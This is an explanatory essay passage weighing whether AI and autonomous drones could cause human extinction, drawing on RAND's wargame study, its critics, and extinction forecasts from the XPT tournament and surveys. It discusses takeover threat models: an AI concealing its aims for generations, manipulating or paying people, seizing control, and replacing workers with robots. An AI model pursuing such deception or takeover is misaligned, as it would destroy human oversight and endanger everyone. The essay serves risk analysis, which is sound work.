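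Climate change surprised the team most. Vermeer thinks ordinary warming would not cause extinction, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Someone who secretly made and released enough of them could leave people nowhere to live. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat" that might refute the hypothesis, and says AI's role in it is unclear. A government could presumably do the same without AI if it could hide the factories' output from international monitors for long enough.

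### How many survivors are enough

A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks that "a few thousand people" could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, an attacker would have to kill all but one in 1.6 million people.

The 800,000 would be less secure than one might expect from their number. If one person in 10,000 survived at random, a village of 500 would have about a 5 percent chance of having any survivors. A city of 10 million would have about 1,000, surrounded by corpses and without running water or food deliveries. Many would have trouble finding one another. Survivors would be much better off if they were whole communities that the disease had never reached, with their families, tools and food supplies intact.

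Vermeer doesn't derive the figure of a few thousand, and the true minimum probably depends on who survives and where. Small groups have sometimes grown quickly. Fewer than 30 people settled Pitcairn Island in the Pacific in 1790, and by 1856 almost 200 lived there, with only occasional help from passing ships. But Pitcairn had a mild climate and good soil, which survivors of a nuclear winter would not have. So it's unclear whether the 820 people left after seven waves of drone attacks would be enough for a recovery.

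A small population would also be more vulnerable to later threats. According to the RAND report, extinction could follow even if a viable group survived the first catastrophe. It is hard to say how quickly this could happen. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long humans and their close relatives have lasted, that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping us out in a given year. At that rate, the risk over 10,000 years would be at most about 1 percent. A few thousand people in a ruined environment would face a higher risk, though early human populations were also small.

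### Four capabilities, applied to drones

The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. It must have the objective of causing extinction.
2. It must control the physical systems that do the killing, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It must be able to keep operating without people to maintain it.
4. It must be able to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough.

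An AI that coordinates a government's drones would already have much of the second capability, whereas an AI trying to fire nuclear missiles would have to get past safeguards that armies have spent decades strengthening. But controlling the drones would not give an AI control of the factories, ports and power stations the fleet depends on.

Deception is also easier in one respect with drones than with gases made to heat the planet. Someone making the gases has to hide the whole enterprise, whereas governments publicize their drone production, so an attacker only has to hide what the drones are for. The first attack would reveal that purpose, however, and an attack on everyone would continue long after that.

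A less obvious obstacle to extinction is the drones' lack of that objective. A drone that attacks anyone its camera detects can be dangerous without aiming for extinction, but it won't plan a third wave of attacks or identify an island that hasn't been searched. Vermeer says none of the study's scenarios could happen by accident, because extinction would take deliberate follow-up after society began to collapse. If the same is true of drones, a faulty command that sent a whole arsenal against civilians would most likely kill a vast number of people without causing extinction, because the weapons would run out.

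A person could supply the missing objective. Few people want everyone dead, but ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out nerve agent attacks in the 1990s, hoped to kill everyone except its several thousand members.

Nobody can yet supply the third capability. The RAND report discusses drones mainly as something an AI might use to spread a pathogen, but argues that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The same shutdown would cut off supplies to armed drones.

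The test is useful, but the team derived it from three scenarios that do not include a robot army. It may also be too strict for some routes to extinction. A pathogen that reached everyone quickly would require no further action, so whoever released it would not need to outlive its victims.

### If control comes first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns on these dangers, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It argued that the RAND team had measured how hard it is to kill everyone, and that an AI would only have to take control. In 1940, the Netherlands had 9 million inhabitants and surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. The same share of today's world population would be about a million people.

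The Observatory says an AI could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan" once it was in control. A commenter defending the RAND study objected that this changes the question, because RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that kill everyone. The reply was that control makes those techniques much easier, and that a ruling AI would not need to act quickly, since it might have billions of years.

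Unlimited time would remove the two biggest obstacles to extinction by drone, which are the search for hidden survivors and the fleet's need for human workers. A ruler with centuries to act could find out where everyone lived and control their food before harming anyone. It could also keep human workers until it had built robots to replace them, gaining the third capability RAND lists after it had taken power.

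The Dutch example is weaker than it looks, though. The ratio leaves out the soldiers who died in several days of fighting before the surrender. The Dutch surrendered because most of them expected to live. People who knew the attacker planned to kill them all would have no reason to give up, so the AI would have to hide its plan, perhaps for generations. Germany also needed a large army and thousands of cooperative local officials to hold the country, and still lost control of it within five years.

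The Observatory is right that RAND's result provides little evidence about the chance of losing control. A reader who learned from Vermeer's article that extinction would be "very hard" for an AI to achieve could easily underestimate the risk of a takeover. But the Observatory suggests only that AI might take control by manipulating people through the media, or by stealing money and hiring them. This isn't detailed enough to test, and another commenter asked for a concrete example.

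Control could also pass to AI without any fighting. Moon and another RAND researcher, Benjamin Boudreaux, later worked on a model of how people might gradually lose their agency, meaning their ability to set and pursue their own goals. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says there might not be "some clear, dramatic moment when we lose it". The loss might even be a relief, as decisions came to seem easier. An off-switch would be little use against this, because people would have to notice that something was wrong before they used it.

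### Why an AI might not need robots

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about superintelligence, think the debate about robot armies misses the point. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligent AI would not need to start with an army. It could earn or steal money online, pay or persuade people to do physical work, and use technology that nobody has thought of yet. They don't claim to know which method it would use, and compare our position to that of a beginner playing a strong chess program, who can predict that it will win but not which moves it will make.

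This is a stronger version of Bogosian's point that keeping existing weapons away from a very advanced AI would hardly matter.

The chess comparison leaves out a disagreement about whether intelligence alone is enough to invent a weapon. A chess program has all the rules and can play millions of practice games on a computer, but an AI trying to invent a weapon might need months of laboratory work, in which experiments fail for reasons it couldn't have calculated. Some forecasters quoted in Hadshar's summary of a 2022 tournament argued that creating a new pathogen would take a lot of new knowledge and many experiments, which intelligence alone does not provide. Others replied that an advanced AI could develop technologies that people do not yet contemplate.

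Intelligence itself may also have limits. Vold and Harris cite AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's speculation, reported in 2015, that every kind of intelligence might run into a "wall-of-complexity". AI has advanced a long way since then, and Bengio has become one of the best-known people warning about its dangers. Nobody has shown where such a wall would be, or that an AI would reach it before becoming dangerous.

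Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would not need a robot army to take over. RAND argues that an AI would need human workers until it had robots good enough to replace them. Both could be right, because an AI that had taken over would still need workers or robots to run the power stations. The robots that replaced human workers would be doing jobs such as repairing cables and making chips, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover them.

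### Five routes compared

| Route | Does the harm spread by itself? | Can it reach isolated people? | Does it need continued supply? | Can people stop it once it has begun? | How many people must cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No | Only if someone transports weapons there and finds the people | Yes: energy, ammunition and repairs | Yes, by force, by cutting off supplies or with a working stop function | Many to build and supply the fleet, but perhaps one to order the attack |
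| Nuclear war | The blasts do not, but smoke and cold could | Partly, through failed harvests | No | Leaders can stop firing, but cannot recall missiles or clear the smoke | A few leaders, plus the crews who launch the weapons |
| Engineered pandemic | Yes | Only if someone carries the disease there | No | Partly, through isolation, vaccines and treatment | Possibly a small group |
| Climate manipulation | Yes | Yes | Only until the attacker has released enough gas | Yes during production, but hardly at all after release | Many, though most need not know the purpose |
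| AI takeover | Possibly, if the AI copies itself | Eventually, if it keeps control | Yes, from people until robots can replace them | Probably at first, but much less so later | Perhaps none who know the aim, but many who keep the machines running |

The last column is the least certain, because it depends on how much work AI can take over from people.

Climate manipulation best fits the popular picture of a weapon with no off-switch that kills everyone. No one could recover the gas once it was released, and its effects would reach even remote islands. Preparation is also slow and hard to hide, so the best time to stop it is before release. Autonomous weapons differ on almost every point of comparison, and every drone that defenders shoot down reduces the harm. Shooting down one missile in a nuclear war also saves lives, but stopping one carrier of a disease may achieve nothing if another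 has already left the city.

Autonomous weapons stand out because fewer people might have a chance to refuse at the moment of attack than with weapons that rely on missile crews or chemical workers.

An attacker could also combine these routes. According to the RAND report, a capable attacker "might choose to employ multiple methods together", for example by following a pandemic with other attacks on the survivors. Drones are poorly suited to attacking the survivors. If a disease killed 99.99 percent of people, the attacker could skip the first four of the seven waves, but the remaining three would cost as much as before. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks several threats together are a more plausible cause of extinction than most threats alone, but still calls total extinction "a very high bar".

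The opposite order is more plausible, with a few drones helping to start a nuclear war that then does most of the killing.

### What forecasters think

The most detailed forecasts of extinction by cause come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 experts, many of them specialists in one of the risks. They made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and then revised them.

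Participants in the tournament estimated the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a separate question about catastrophes, which the tournament defined as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The table gives the superforecasters' medians, as Hadshar reports them. It also gives the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates from *The Precipice* (2020), which cover all existential catastrophes in the following century.

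| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 11% | 17% |

The experts thought extinction was more likely than the superforecasters did. Their median probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Specialists in AI put extinction by AI at 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' figure, and the experts' median for extinction by nuclear war was 0.55 percent.

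The fourth column is only a rough guide because it divides one median by another. It suggests that the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe would almost always leave survivors, but that roughly one AI catastrophe in six would leave none. The difference makes sense if an AI, unlike a nuclear war, might keep pursuing survivors.

Many of the forecasters' reasons for doubting extinction would apply equally to drones. Hadshar quotes one team that put the population of the Sahara at two million and the number of people in uncontacted tribes at about ten thousand, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. Another team argued that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons, because neither would threaten it. That is a good argument about an AI that kills people who get in its way, but it doesn't apply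 to one whose objective is extinction or one that makes the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of something else.

The forecasters and the scenario writers disagree on how to rank the risks. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Ord thought engineered pandemics were more than 30 times as likely as nuclear war to do so, and the RAND team also took pathogens more seriously than nuclear war.

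#### Older and newer surveys

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed people attending a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median estimates were 19 percent for extinction from any cause before 2100 and 5 percent for extinction caused by superintelligent AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that most of the total came from emerging or future technologies. The survey is mainly of historical interest, because the respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes and answered before today's AI existed.

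A much larger survey in 2023 asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines that reported a 5 percent chance. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. The median was therefore below 10 percent with one wording and at least 10 percent with another. Katja Grace, who led the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made its methods seem weaker than they are.

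More recent surveys have often covered other kinds of harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, published in 2026, experts gave a roughly 25 percent chance that two more of the world's largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. That forecast is relevant to the fear of robotic coups, but it does not address whether such a regime would be permanent or whether anyone would die.

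#### No figure for autonomous weapons

None of these surveys gives a separate estimate for extinction by autonomous weapons. The closest category in the 2008 survey was all wars, including civil wars, with a median estimate of 4 percent. RAND (2024) assessed six hazards for the US Department of Homeland Security: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Autonomous weapons could be counted under AI, under war or under neither.

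One XPT team mentioned slaughterbots. Its members thought these drones could kill all the civilians in an area, but pointed out that existing explosives could do the same and that defences against small drones might work well after several years. They saw drones as one more way to kill many people in one place.

Without a survey figure, there is little to compare Turchin's estimate of about 1 percent with. It looks high against the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes combined, which is also about 1 percent, but it is only a sixth of the experts' total. Turchin's estimate also depends on special conditions that nobody asked the forecasters to consider.

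### Why these numbers deserve limited trust

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for decades, so the XPT rewarded participants partly for predicting what other participants would say. The fifth of superforecasters who were best at this gave a median estimate of 0.088 percent for extinction by AI, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. They may have had better judgement, or they may only have known how other superforecasters think.

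In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that percentages nudge people towards numbers between 1 and 99. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. The employee expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about probabilities.

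The experts were also an unusual group. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and people in that movement tend to take extinction more seriously than most. Half of the experts dropped out before the end. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, did not materially change either side's views.

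The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked shorter-term forecasts on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate and beat educated members of the public, but both groups underestimated AI progress. The forecasts closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

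Their figures for AI may therefore be too low. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human workers would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 percent to 6 percent. Faster progress makes the arrival of such AI by 2070 more likely. But the participants could have misjudged how fast AI would improve and still be right about how hard it is to kill everyone.

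ÓhÉigeartaigh gives a more basic reason for caution. Some causes of extinction are so rare that there is little data on them, others have never occurred, and the risk from combinations of causes is too complicated to calculate. Ord meant the estimates in *The Precipice* to show only the right order of magnitude, but critics think they are still too high for climate change and engineered pandemics.

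Individual estimates vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, gives 99.99 percent for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20 percent for Elon Musk and 10 to 25 percent for Dario Amodei. Some people count the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control as "doom" and others mean only extinction, so they were not all answering the same question. Geoffrey Hinton, who gives 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".
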